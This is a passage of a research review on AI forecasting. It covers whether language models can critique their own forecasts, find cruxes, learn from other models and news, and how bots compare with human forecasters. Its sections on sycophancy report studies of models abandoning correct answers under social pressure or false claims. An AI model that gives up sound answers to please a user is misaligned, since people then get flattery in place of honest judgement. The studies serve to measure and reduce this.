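Sarfati and colleagues never told their model to criticize its forecast, so the 4% of wrong answers corrected during reasoning doesn't measure how often self-critique succeeds. A model told to look for objections might consider facts it would otherwise miss. An early answer can also be good, in which case reasoning should confirm it.

The results give reason to doubt that longer reasoning alone will produce useful objections. They also suggest a better experiment, in which researchers could make the model give a probability on a yes-or-no question before the reasoning, after it, and again after a critique (or, for comparison, after neutral text). If the critique changed the forecast, the researchers could delete its main objection and make the model give a probability again. If the forecast stayed at the revised figure, it would not have depended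 on that objection.

Even when a model finds a fault in its reasoning, it may not correct it. In *AhaPro*, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models rebus puzzles, which represent words with pictures and symbols. The models often noticed a conflict in their reasoning but failed to fix it, or found a better answer but failed to adopt it. Further tests suggested that the earlier reasoning itself may hinder revision.

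Goel and colleagues saw something similar when they started several agents from the poor forecasts of the weakest one, Qwen3.6 Plus. Even after three months of news and repeated negative scores, none of them reached 0, the score for making no forecast, though GPT-5.5 did much better when it started from its own forecasts. Goel and colleagues attribute this to anchoring. But the agents' instructions said, "Do NOT re-predict questions from scratch unless you find specific new evidence", so some of them may have kept bad forecasts because they were told to.

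## Whether a model can name what its forecast depends on

An objection is a good reason to revise a forecast only if it concerns something the forecast depends on. For the disputed merger, a critic could write a page about the companies' finances without giving any reason to move from 80%, because that figure came from the record of similar courts. A crux is a factual sub-question whose answer could change the forecast, such as whether the hearing falls before the deadline. In *Double crux*, Sabien (2017) used the idea to help two people who disagree find a second statement that they also disagree about and that matters to both of their views.

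In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber and colleagues apply the idea to many forecasts of the same event. They define a crux as a sub-question on which a model's forecasts differ and whose answer might have changed the conclusion. If the model assumes in some runs that the hearing is on 10 June and in others that it is on 8 July, the date is a crux. If it assumes 10 June in every run, the date is not a crux in this sense, even if it is wrong.

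### Three ways to find cruxes

Reber and colleagues compared three methods:

- **Predicted cruxes:** before seeing any forecast, a model names the facts that the forecasts will disagree about.
- **Single-forecast cruxes:** a model reads one finished forecast and lists the facts it relies on.
- **Discovered cruxes:** a model compares every pair of finished forecasts and lists the facts on which the two take different sides.

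The discovered cruxes were the standard for judging the other two kinds. All the forecasts dated from February and March 2026, before anyone knew the outcomes.

Fifty-nine of the events were games in the American college basketball tournament. GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, made nine forecasts of each game and also predicted and extracted the cruxes. Each team had three scouting reports, and each forecast used one report per team. To predict the cruxes, the model read all six reports, so it had all the evidence its forecasts would use.

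The other 15 events were Metaculus questions. GPT-5 nano forecast each one about 30 times, searching the web again each time. The larger GPT-5.4 predicted the cruxes from the text of the question alone.

Some of the prompts for predicting cruxes resemble self-critique. In one of the 11 Metaculus prompts, the model has to make the strongest case for a high probability, then argue for a low one and "Attack every argument you just made", and finally identify the facts on which the two cases differ. Schoenegger and colleagues had judged prompts of this kind by accuracy. Reber and colleagues instead tested whether the model's answers identify the points on which forecasts actually differ. But they pooled the answers to all the prompts, so the results don't show whether attacking a case works better than just asking for cruxes.

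### Why raw overlap misleads

Two cruxes can be the same question in different words, so Reber and colleagues had a language model score each pair for whether answering one would also answer the other. A program then grouped similar cruxes into clusters. The overlap is the share of clusters that contain both predicted and discovered cruxes.

Suppose a model predicts three cruxes for the merger, and a comparison of its forecasts discovers three more.

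| Cluster | Predicted cruxes | Discovered cruxes |
|---|---|---|
| Backlog | Does the court have a backlog? Is the court behind with its cases? | None |
| Hearing date | None | Is the hearing after 30 June? Has the court set a hearing for July? |
| Postponement | Will the companies ask for a postponement? | Will the companies request more time? |

Only the postponement cluster contains both kinds, so the overlap is one in three clusters, or 33%. The overlap expected by chance can be found by keeping the clusters fixed and shuffling the labels "predicted" and "discovered" among the six cruxes. Whichever label the first crux in a cluster gets, three of the other five have the opposite label, so each cluster of two has a 60% chance of containing both kinds. The actual overlap is well below this 60% baseline.

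If the matching is stricter and pairs only the two questions about postponement, the other four cruxes each form their own cluster, and the overlap falls to one cluster in five, or 20%. The baseline falls much further, to 60% ÷ 5 = 12%, because a cluster with one crux cannot contain both kinds. The overlap is now above its baseline, although the model predicted the same cruxes.

This baseline is demanding because it is the overlap to expect if both lists were drawn from the same pool. An overlap below it means that the lists concern different things or express them differently. It does not mean that the model did worse than someone who named questions at random, since questions about irrelevant subjects would score close to zero.

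### How well the lists matched

Reber and colleagues scored 25 predicted and 25 discovered cruxes for each event. For the basketball games, the overlap averaged 13.4% against a baseline of 39.2%, and 55 of the 59 games fell below their own baseline. For the Metaculus questions, the overlap averaged 39.9% against a baseline of 70.9%, and 13 of the 15 questions fell below their own baseline. The Metaculus figures are higher partly because the clusters were broader. Fifty cruxes formed about 20 clusters for a typical game, but only about five for a Metaculus question.

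When Reber and colleagues split the discovered basketball cruxes at random into two halves, the halves overlapped 3.4 times as much as the predicted and discovered lists did, so the discovered cruxes were not simply too varied for any list to match. The result was similar for the 29 games where the forecasts disagreed about the winner (16.0% against 40.5%).

Single-forecast cruxes had an unfair advantage at first, because some discovered cruxes came from comparisons that included the same forecast. Reber and colleagues removed those cruxes and scored both methods against the rest. In the table, a discovered crux counts as covered if its cluster also contains a predicted or single-forecast crux.

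| Events and method | Overlap | Baseline | Discovered cruxes covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball, predicted | 14.6% | 41.4% | 25.7% |
| Basketball, single forecast | 18.8% | 25.1% | 28.6% |
| Metaculus, predicted | 35.1% | 56.9% | 80.3% |
| Metaculus, single forecast | 48.5% | 44.0% | 82.9% |

Cruxes from a finished forecast came much closer to the baseline, and on Metaculus they did not fall short of it. The two methods covered about the same share of the discovered cruxes, but a single forecast used far fewer questions, about 12 for each game and six for each Metaculus question, compared with 25 predicted ones.

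On Metaculus, the predicted cruxes covered 80% of the discovered ones, so GPT-5.4 usually named the right general subject. This was not difficult because the clusters were so broad, and shuffled labels would have covered 94%. Still, the 80% coverage is hard to reconcile with the paper's summary that predicted cruxes have "little relation" to the ones that emerge from the forecasts.

The single-forecast method is closer to ordinary self-critique, because a model reviewing its forecast can read what it wrote. The results suggest that the model can find some, but not all, of the points on which its forecasts vary. In basketball, comparing two forecasts gave about four distinct cruxes and comparing all nine gave 28, with no sign of levelling off. A model that read one forecast perfectly would still miss many of these, because the opposing view appears only in other runs.

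### Predicting its own cruxes or another model's

A model with special insight into its own reasoning should predict the cruxes of its own forecasts better than the cruxes of another model's forecasts. Reber and colleagues tested this by having GPT-5.4 nano and Qwen3 32B swap the roles of forecasting, predicting cruxes and extracting them.

A model had an advantage of only about one percentage point when predicting its own cruxes. It gained about another point when it also extracted the discovered cruxes, presumably because both lists were then in its own style. By comparison, changing the extracting model moved the results by 6 to 14 points. The models seem to have predicted what generally matters in a basketball game, which another model can do about equally well. A list like that can be sensible but still miss the assumption behind a particular forecast.

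### The Frontier Airlines forecast

The overlap was only 8.3% for a Metaculus question on whether the parent company of Frontier, an American budget airline, would file for bankruptcy before 1 May 2026. The predicted cruxes were general, such as whether Frontier would keep enough cash and whether weak demand would hurt its revenue. The discovered cruxes included the bankruptcy of a rival, Spirit Airlines, and Frontier's Altman Z-score, which estimates bankruptcy risk from a company's accounts. Both came from web searches made during forecasting. GPT-5.4 could have known about Spirit, which filed for bankruptcy in 2024, but is unlikely to have known a Z-score from February 2026.

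Reber and colleagues print one of the Frontier forecasts almost in full. The forecasting system made three estimates of 8%, 8% and 46%, and combined them into 16%. It then critiqued its forecast and, in a final step, lowered it to 10%. The stated reasons were that Frontier had plenty of cash and had not filed for bankruptcy by 1 May.

The critique only repeated two points already used in all three estimates. The second point also could not have been known on 1 March, when the system made this forecast. The system may have mistaken the fact that Frontier had not yet filed for the answer to the question.

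The mistake had a large effect. A calculation stored with the forecast starts at 46%, multiplies the odds by a factor for each piece of evidence, and ends at 8%. Two of its nine factors are based on the supposed absence of a filing by 1 May. Without them, it gives 83%. That isn't a sensible forecast either, because the calculation counts the industry's troubles several times, but the difference shows how much the result depended on a fact that nobody could have known. Comparing the three estimates would not have exposed the mistake, because all three contained it.

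The forecast also counted Spirit's troubles as a reason to expect trouble at Frontier. A critic might have objected that if Spirit failed, its passengers may switch to Frontier. Spirit later shut down, as The Mining Journal's *Summer travelers who relied on Spirit Airlines may struggle to find budget alternatives* (2026) describes. Frontier announced an adjusted profit and record revenue of $1.36 billion, according to a German news report, *Frontier Airlines schreibt überraschend schwarze Zahlen*. These facts don't show how much Frontier gained from Spirit's decline, but they suggest the objection was worth raising.

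### Whether the discovered cruxes matter

Two forecasts can differ on a fact that neither depends on. One discovered crux for the game between Iowa State and Kentucky was whether Iowa State had forced Arizona State into 23 turnovers (losses of the ball) on 7 March. One scouting report mentioned this result and another might have left it out. Few forecasters would change their pick if the true number were 21.

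A predicted crux for the same game was whether free throws would decide it. According to one report, Iowa State ranked 340th in the country at free throws and this was a real weakness, so the predicted crux may well have been the more important of the two. Reber and colleagues counted every crux equally and acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the cruxes the model missed would have changed the forecast.

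The method for matching cruxes adds more uncertainty. It recognised only about two thirds of the pairs that another language model judged to be the same. Only three of the 34 matching pairs in that check joined a predicted crux to a discovered one, far too few to measure accuracy on the comparisons that determine the overlap. Nobody compared the judgements with people's.

The matching could have missed pairs in which one question was vague and the other specific. In basketball, 91% of discovered cruxes included a value, such as a number of turnovers, but only 32% of predicted ones did. When Reber and colleagues asked for more specific predictions, 97% included a value. The baseline fell from about 42% to 33%, but the overlap stayed at about 17%. Vague wording therefore explains part of the gap between the overlap and the baseline, but asking for specific predictions did not help the model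 find more of the discovered cruxes.

The basketball result went in the same direction for three open-weight models, but these were also far from the strongest available. On Metaculus, the stronger predictor lacked the search results that the forecasts had used. Repeating its predictions also changed the gap by about ten percentage points, so the direction of that result is more trustworthy than its size. Most importantly for self-critique, Reber and colleagues did not test whether showing the forecaster the missed cruxes would change or improve its forecasts.

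### Cruxes that move a prediction market

A better measure of importance would be whether the answer to a crux changes an informed forecast. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, used the prices on Polymarket for this. They gave eight models the same news articles about each of 293 questions and asked for one crux that would resolve within a window of up to 30 days. They then compared the market's average probability in the 24 hours before the crux resolved, p, with its average in the 24 hours after, p′. The score in bits is

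p′ log₂(p′/p) + (1 − p′) log₂((1 − p′)/(1 − p)).

It is zero if the price stays the same and increases as the price moves further in either direction.

In October 2025, for example, one market was on whether any jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6's crux was whether police would identify or arrest a suspect. When police arrested two people, the market probability rose from about 24% to 43%, and the crux scored 0.135 bits. DeepSeek V3.1's crux was whether a suspect would be both arrested and charged. The charges came four days later, after the probability had already risen, so this very similar crux scored only 0.002 bits.

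| Crux or comparison | Average score | Average price movement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, the best model | 0.016 bits | 2.7 points |
| Random time in the window | 0.007 bits | 1.9 points |
| Best time in the window, chosen with hindsight | 0.129 bits | 13.1 points |

Only three of the eight models tested, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4, scored significantly above the random baseline, and the significance tests were not corrected for the number of models. More capable models tended to score higher, so later ones may do better. No model could be expected to reach the hindsight score, because some of the largest price movements came from events nobody could foresee.

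The scores may also understate how useful the cruxes were. About 64% of them resolved to no because the event they described did not happen by the deadline. The market could have adjusted to this gradually over the preceding weeks, leaving little movement on the day. But unrelated news on the same day could also raise a score.

To test more directly whether cruxes were useful, Dai and colleagues gave the cruxes and their eventual answers to three other models and had those models forecast the original questions. With Claude Opus 4.6's cruxes, the average Brier score improved from 0.198 to 0.176. AUC also rose, from 0.690 to 0.730, so greater caution cannot explain the whole gain. GPT-5.4's cruxes improved the Brier score slightly but not AUC.

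This is good evidence that the answer to a well-chosen question can improve a forecast. But along with the question, the forecasters received information from the future, which self-critique cannot supply.

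## Criticism from other models and from new information

An outside critic may know something the forecaster does not, or weigh the same facts differently. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) tested whether language models benefit from this kind of criticism, using 202 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament for AI forecasters in the second quarter of 2025.

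Three models first forecast each question separately and gave their reasons. Each then read the other two forecasts and reasons, considered whether they contained convincing arguments it had missed, and answered again, with instructions not to feel obliged to change its forecast. Schneider and Schramm compared the group's median forecast before and after this exchange, so the first median already included the benefit of combining three forecasts.

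Some groups consisted of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others had three copies of one of these models. The models received three parts of background information from comments on Metaculus. For a question about unemployment claims, one part gave the latest national figures, another covered layoffs and hiring, and the third compared states. In half the experiments every model got all three parts, and in the other half each got a different one.

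| Group and information | Log loss before | Log loss after | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models, all the information | 0.501 | 0.481 | −0.020 | 0.017 |
| Different models, one part each | 0.475 | 0.453 | −0.022 | 0.18 |
| Copies of one model, all the information | 0.525 | 0.545 | +0.020 | 0.14 |
| Copies of one model, one part each | 0.517 | 0.525 | +0.008 | 0.72 |

Three different models with the same information improved their log loss by about 4% (lower is better), and their Brier score improved similarly (p = 0.014). When the information was divided among the models, the improvement was just as large but varied much more between questions, so it could be due to chance. Copies of one model got slightly worse, which could also be due to chance. With shared information, their log loss rose by 0.020, and almost all of that increase came from the Gemini groups, which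 were the least accurate to begin with.

Schneider and Schramm did not correct for making four comparisons. The simplest correction multiplies each p-value by four, which raises 0.017 to 0.068, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The evidence for a difference between mixed groups and copies is a little stronger. With shared information, their changes differed by 0.040, about two and a half times the standard error estimated from the published figures, assuming the two sets of results are independent.

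### Why copies learn little from each other

Schneider and Schramm suggest that copies of a model make correlated errors, because they share the same training. If n forecasters have errors with the same variance σ², and any two of those errors have a correlation of c, the variance of their average error is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)c)/n.

Averaging three forecasts removes two thirds of the error variance if their errors are uncorrelated, but only 7% if the correlation is 0.9. Correlated errors also make criticism less effective. If copies of a model share a mistaken assumption about a court's calendar, each will probably find the others' reasoning convincing.

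The experiment doesn't rule out other explanations for the gain in mixed groups. A weaker model may have learned from a stronger one, or the models may have moved towards each other's numbers without weighing the arguments. Suppose three models start at 60%, 70% and 95%, with a median of 70% and a mean of 75%. If each moves halfway to the mean, the median becomes 72.5%. Some of the improvement could come from this shift of the median towards the mean, which would matter less for copies of the same model if they disagreed less initially. A comparison group that saw the other forecasts without the reasons would help show whether the reasons contributed to the gain.

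The background information did not significantly improve the models' first forecasts. If it was useless, the models had nothing to gain by pooling it, which would explain why dividing it made no difference. But the test was imprecise. In the mixed groups, full information lowered log loss by an estimated 0.038, nearly twice the gain from deliberation, with a standard error of 0.039. In the groups of copies, the estimate was only 0.008.

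In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of giving forecasters different information, using actual documents. Three copies of GPT-5.4 mini forecast 250 Polymarket questions, with up to 20 documents per question. In the main version, all three copies read the most relevant half of the documents, and each also read a separate share of the rest. They then exchanged their arguments and cited documents, but not their probabilities, and forecast again.

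| What the copies read | What they exchanged | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| The same documents | Arguments and probabilities | 0.182 |
| The same documents | Arguments | 0.165 |
| Partly different documents | Nothing | 0.170 |
| Partly different documents | Probabilities | 0.169 |
| Partly different documents | Arguments | 0.165 |

The first version did worse than giving every question a 23% chance, which would have scored 0.178. After one exchange, the copies' disagreement had fallen by about three quarters and their errors had become almost perfectly correlated. In one case, all three copies relied on the same misleading document. When the documents were divided among the copies, one reached a different view and corrected the others with its argument.

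Li and colleagues credit most of the improvement to the divided documents. But on these questions, hiding the probabilities improved the score just as much when the copies read the same documents. On a second set of 231 questions, dividing the documents improved the score to 0.221, compared with 0.243 for hiding the probabilities alone. Exchanging arguments contributed little by itself. With divided documents, it improved the score by only 0.005, which could be chance.

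A model that critiques its own forecast is at a disadvantage because it has the same evidence as before and can see its earlier number. These copies at least made their forecasts separately, unlike the copies that He and colleagues assigned to opposite sides of a debate.

### How forecasts respond to news

News can directly supply a fact that a model's forecast was missing. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, first released in September 2025 and later revised, introduced EvolveCast, a test with 1,613 pairs of a news item and a forecasting question, based on 203 Metaculus questions. The models forecast each question as of the day it opened, then again as of the day of the news, with the item's title and headline in the prompt. The test compared the change in each model's forecast with the change in Metaculus's human forecast.

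One study tested three small reasoning models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and the ordinary models they were based on. The direction of change between a model's two written forecasts (up, down or unchanged) matched the crowd's 22% to 35% of the time. Choosing one of the three at random would match 33% of the time. Giving the reasoning models all the news since the question opened did not help consistently, and neither did showing them the human forecast.

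The researchers call the updates inconsistent or too conservative. Their results better support "inconsistent", because the models often changed their forecasts when the crowd did not. The evidence for conservatism comes mainly from another version of the test, in which the models only had to say which way the news should move the forecast, and the two larger models often answered "still" (no change). Agreement with the crowd rose to as much as 49% in this version, so the models had understood more of the news than their probabilities showed.

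The study is also a poor guide to how much a model should have changed its forecast. The models gave probabilities on a scale from 1 to 10, so they could not match a four-point change in the human forecast. The study's formula for converting the human forecast turns 100% into 73% but leaves 50% unchanged, which shrinks upward movements. The crowd could also have reacted to much more than one headline.

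EvolveCast measures agreement with human forecasters, not accuracy. This is reasonable because an accuracy score would reward a model that jumped to 100% on weak evidence and happened to be right. But a model that disagreed with the crowd because it understood the news better would score badly.

Newer models respond more reliably to new information, at least in simpler cases. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) gave models an everyday inference, for example that it has rained because the ground is wet and people are carrying umbrellas. Jhang then told them one new fact that made the conclusion more or less likely, such as a water festival taking place nearby. Across 15 set-ups, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the probability they gave the conclusion moved 16 to 29 points in the right direction on average. In 13 of the set-ups, it moved 2 to 9 points less when the prompt attributed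 the fact to "someone". Moving less in that case is sensible, but nobody knows how large these changes should be, because the data contain only the correct direction.

Goel and colleagues compared forecasts of real events with prices on Polymarket. GPT-5.5's revisions moved broadly with the market, lagging behind it on Nepal's next prime minister and running ahead of it on the Super Bowl and a presidential runoff in Portugal. The model did much worse than the market on the Grammy awards and a British by-election. These are selected examples, but they make it unlikely that EvolveCast's results for small models also apply to the best recent models.

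### Stubborn about an answer and quick to abandon it

A model may respond differently to an objection when it can see its earlier answer. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of seeing that answer from the effect of the objection. They asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city and calculated each model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the two answers. The models then received advice, supposedly from another language model whose stated accuracy ranged from 50% to 100%, and answered again.

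The other model was fictitious, and the experimenters decided whether its advice agreed with the first answer, opposed it or was blank. In half the trials, they also replaced the first answer with "xx" so that the model being tested could not see it. This experiment is impossible with people, because they would remember their first answer.

In the main results, Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google, changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. With opposing advice, it did so 85.0% and 39.2% of the time, respectively. When the answer was visible and the advice was blank, it never changed its answer. Seeing its own answer raised its confidence by about 21 points, although this gave it no new information.

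In a separate test with very easy questions, the experimenters replaced Gemma's right answer with the wrong one, and Gemma changed it 74.5% of the time, so it was not just copying the answer it saw. It seems to have favoured its first answer because that answer was its own. When the prompt attributed the first answer to another model, Gemma changed it about as often when it was visible (33.2% of the time) as when it was hidden (31.3%).

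To judge the response to advice, Kumaran and colleagues used Bayes' rule. If a model has confidence c in its answer, and an adviser with accuracy a chooses the other one, its confidence should become

c(1 − a)/(c(1 − a) + (1 − c)a).

For example, a model that is 80% confident should drop to 63% when an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, disagreeing advice lowered its confidence by an average of 2.58 times as much as it should under the rule. In the example, a drop that large would take the model from 80% to about 36%, so it would switch answers. Gemma gave agreeing advice only about 1.1 times the weight it should have.

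Advice that is right half the time on a two-way choice is no better than a coin flip and should not change an answer. Yet when an adviser with this accuracy disagreed with Gemma, the model switched its answer more than half the time if its initial confidence had been below 77%. Some of these switches were random variation, since Gemma also changed some hidden answers when the advice was blank. But it did so far less often, so the disagreement itself must have had a considerable effect.

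A model can be both stubborn and too ready to yield, because seeing its own answer makes it too confident and disagreement makes it lose too much confidence. When Gemma was shown both its first answer and a disagreement, the two errors partly cancelled, leaving it about 9 points more confident in that answer than Bayes' rule implies. When the answer was hidden, it was 30 points less confident than the rule implies. A revised forecast could likewise look reasonable because these errors offset each other, even if the model weighed the objection poorly.

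The larger Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o behaved similarly. OpenAI's o1-preview also favoured its own answers when it could see them, but the researchers could not measure its confidence. All these models are now old, and the questions had known answers. Still, Goel and colleagues saw newer forecasting agents treat reasons and lessons from their own notes as facts, which led to overconfident mistakes.

Self-critique resembles the trials with a visible answer and no advice, in which Gemma never changed its answer. But telling a model to find the errors in a forecast implies that there are some, and the model may treat that as disagreement. Small differences in wording could therefore affect whether the same model keeps or abandons its forecast.

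When a model changes its written forecast, its assessment of the event may not have changed. Kumaran (2026) argues in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that the confidence a model writes down mainly reflects how ready it is to commit to an answer, and that the probabilities it assigns to possible answers follow the evidence more closely. If so, a model that goes from 80% to 70% after a critique may only have become less willing to commit to its forecast.

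### Judgement or compliance

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with what a user seems to believe. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) distinguishes it from rational revision, in which a model changes its answer because the user offers new evidence or a good argument. A sycophantic model instead responds to social pressure, changing its answer because the user sounds certain.

In the merger example, a critic might point out that the hearing is on 8 July, or only insist that 80% is too high. If the forecast falls equally far in both cases, the hearing date had no influence of its own. The second critic's opinion may still deserve some weight, because she may know something she hasn't mentioned. *BASIL* (2025) therefore treats a user's belief as a kind of evidence and examines how much it should change the model's probability.

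The desire to please may not be the main reason that models abandon correct answers. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 by adding a false claim to exam questions that the models had answered correctly. The models adopted the claim more often when it came from an apparently reliable source than from the user, and the rate increased with the source's stated accuracy. It made little difference whether the user or only a private grader would see the answer.

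In another test, half the claims were correct and contradicted a wrong answer. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the user's claims and 27% of a reliable source's claims. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. Opus looks much less sycophantic, but it also rejected most of the claims that deserved to be taken seriously. Prompts that warned the models against deferring to the user also made them less responsive to reliable sources.

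Shapira and colleagues found a partial explanation inside two small open models. Out of each model's billions of weights, they set to zero the 1,000 that contributed most to sycophantic answers. The models then deferred less to users but also accepted fewer valid corrections. Their general abilities barely changed. When the researchers instead chose weights using only claims from reliable sources, about a third were the same ones.

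A model's judgement is therefore better measured by whether it revises more when its forecast is wrong than when it is right. We can learn little about its judgement from how often it revises overall. In the code reviews in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, a complaint that identified no fault lowered the models' confidence about equally whether or not the code met the requirement. The strongest models lost more confidence when the code did meet it. Such a complaint acts as a uniform correction to a model's confidence and does not help it find errors.

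The models did better when they filled in the paper's checklist before reading the criticism. In a test on reports and calculations, mistaken criticism led them to spoil 55% of sound drafts under the usual procedure and 12% with the checklist. They still fixed 23 of 25 flawed drafts after valid criticism, compared with 24 without the checklist, so the improvement did not come from ignoring all criticism. When they filled in the checklist after reading the criticism, they spoiled 45% of sound drafts.

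The same precaution would be easy to try with forecasts. Before any critique, a model could record its predicted hearing date, its confidence in that date, and how much its 80% forecast depends on it. If the critic then gave a different date, the model could look up the hearing date.

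## Self-checking in forecasting tournaments and forecasting agents

Companies, academics and hobbyists now build bots that search for news about a question, run one or more language models on it several times, and combine the answers. Some bots also tell a model to criticise its forecast before submitting it. The best bots forecast about as well as the best people, so it would be useful to know how much self-criticism contributes to their accuracy. Rankings alone can't show this, because strong bots differ from weak ones in many ways.

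The most direct comparison with people comes from FutureEval, a series of tournaments run by Metaculus. A team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. If the bots gave probability p to what happened and the professionals gave it q, the bots' head-to-head score is

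100 × ln(p/q).

A score of zero means that the teams did equally well. A score of −20 means that where the professionals gave 80% to the actual outcome, the bots gave about 65%. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the bots' average scores:

| Season | Bots' average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
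| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer result is a statistical tie (p = 0.935), but that p-value implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so either team could be somewhat better. Metaculus made the same point about the spring result, when the professionals scored better on 64% of the questions but the bots often won by larger margins. Four of the ten individual professionals still finished ahead of every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

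People and bots compete as individuals in the Metaculus Cup, which ranks them by total peer score. A peer score compares a forecaster with the other entrants, using a similar logarithmic formula. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a bot called laertes led the summer Cup on 20 August 2026, with other bots in fourth and fifth place. AI systems had taken the top two places when the Cup ended in September, as Agence France-Presse reported in October, and no AI had won it before.

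ForecastBench uses Brier scores adjusted for question difficulty. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and half from data such as share prices. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked highest, and the p-value for its difference from superforecasters was 0.41.

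The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and its extrapolations from them become less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares newer models with a snapshot of human performance. The objection is fair, though Good Judgment has an interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions. FutureEval avoids the problem because its professionals forecast at the same time as the bots.

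ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price on market questions. *The copier line* reports that 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than that price and that none demonstrably beat it. A system that starts from the market price can easily make its forecast worse by criticising it, because traders have probably already considered any obvious objection.

### Self-checks in the instructions

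In 2024 Danny Halawi and colleagues built one of the first systems to come close to the accuracy of human crowds. They prompted the model to give reasons for no and for yes, write an initial probability, and judge whether it was too confident or not confident enough. The "Yes vs. No" prompt that Schoenegger and colleagues later tested has the same steps. Halawi and colleagues measured how much worse their system did without fine-tuning and without news articles, but did not measure the effect of the confidence check separately.

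Newer systems prompt models with a more specific question. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replayed 230 Polymarket events from March to May 2026 and had models forecast each one at several dates before its outcome, using only news published by that date. To counter confirmation bias, the instructions told models to consider "what would have to be true for this forecast to be wrong?" This is a form of consider-the-opposite that asks models for a possible cause of error instead of a general admission of doubt.

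The 12 models forecast without research tools, with tools, and with tools plus a notebook of their earlier findings. This study's Brier score adds up the squared errors for every possible answer, so on a yes-or-no question it is twice the usual score. A forecast that divided the probability equally among the answers would have scored 0.771.

| Forecaster | No tools | Research tools | Tools and notebook |
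|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.650 | 0.554 | 0.546 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.698 | 0.564 | 0.571 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.725 | 0.589 | 0.605 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.805 | 0.655 | 0.666 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.896 | 0.699 | 0.696 |

The market's forecasts scored 0.498, better than any model. Tools improved every model's score by 0.096 to 0.197. The instructions for models without tools also told them to ask how they could be wrong, yet four of the 12 scored worse than they would have by giving every answer the same probability.

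Without tools, the models' scores hardly changed as the outcome approached. With tools but no notebook, the models averaged 0.670 during the first third of each event and 0.606 during the final third. Between consecutive dates, the score improved by an average of 0.071 when the most new evidence had appeared and 0.007 when the least had. Repeating the question about being wrong therefore led to little improvement without new evidence, although the question could still have helped equally at every date.

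The notebook let each model review its previous assessment, evidence and open questions. It improved the scores of six models and worsened those of the other six. GPT-5.6 Sol's apparent gain coincided with fewer unusable answers, which the researchers had scored as equal probabilities. On questions where GPT-5.6 Sol gave usable answers both with and without the notebook, it scored 0.001 worse with the notebook. The clearest benefit was a lower cost per forecast, which fell by a median of 24% for the five proprietary models.

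### Better judgement from the same articles

A follow-up, *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), trained the open-weight model GLM-4.5-Air with reinforcement learning on earlier Forecast-Dojo events. The model's instructions again included asking how its forecast could be wrong. Training improved its score on the test events from 0.731 to 0.626.

The researchers then tested how much of the improvement came from better research and how much from better judgement. They collected the articles that the model had found before and after training, and gave both sets to several models that could not search for more. The articles found after training improved these models' scores by only 0.011 to 0.016. But when the trained and untrained models read the same articles, the trained one scored 0.058 to 0.060 better.

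This second gain matters for self-critique because it shows that a model can forecast much better from evidence it already has. The untrained model did not do this, even though its research instructions already included the self-check. But the gain may not have come from finding flaws in particular forecasts. The trained model was 0.035 better even with no articles, so part of its advantage was probably a general improvement in how it assigned probabilities.

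The way rewards were scaled in training had an even larger effect. In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at each question and learns from the difference between each attempt's reward and the group's average. The standard method also divides that difference by the spread of the group's rewards. When the researchers rewarded the model with a logarithmic score, this division worsened its Brier score from 0.687 to 0.779, though its top answers were right about as often. The forecasts had become too extreme, and the instruction to look for ways of being wrong evidently did not prevent this.

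### What tournament bot makers report

Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best* compares the spring 2026 tournament scores of about 40 bots with their makers' survey answers. One question was whether the bot used a language model to critique or red-team its forecasts.

| Feature of the bot | Correlation with score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 made the final forecast | +0.42 |
| Checked similar questions or markets | +0.34 |
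| Scraped web pages | +0.33 |
| Researched sub-questions | +0.24 |
| Self-critique or red team | −0.07 |
| Combined several forecasts | −0.19 |
| Made forecasts more extreme with a formula | −0.30 |

None of these correlations was significant after correction for the 33 features tested. With 41 bots, the true correlation for self-critique could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to +0.2. The bots' makers also chose which features to include, so a bot with a critique step may have had a weaker model or less thorough research than the others.

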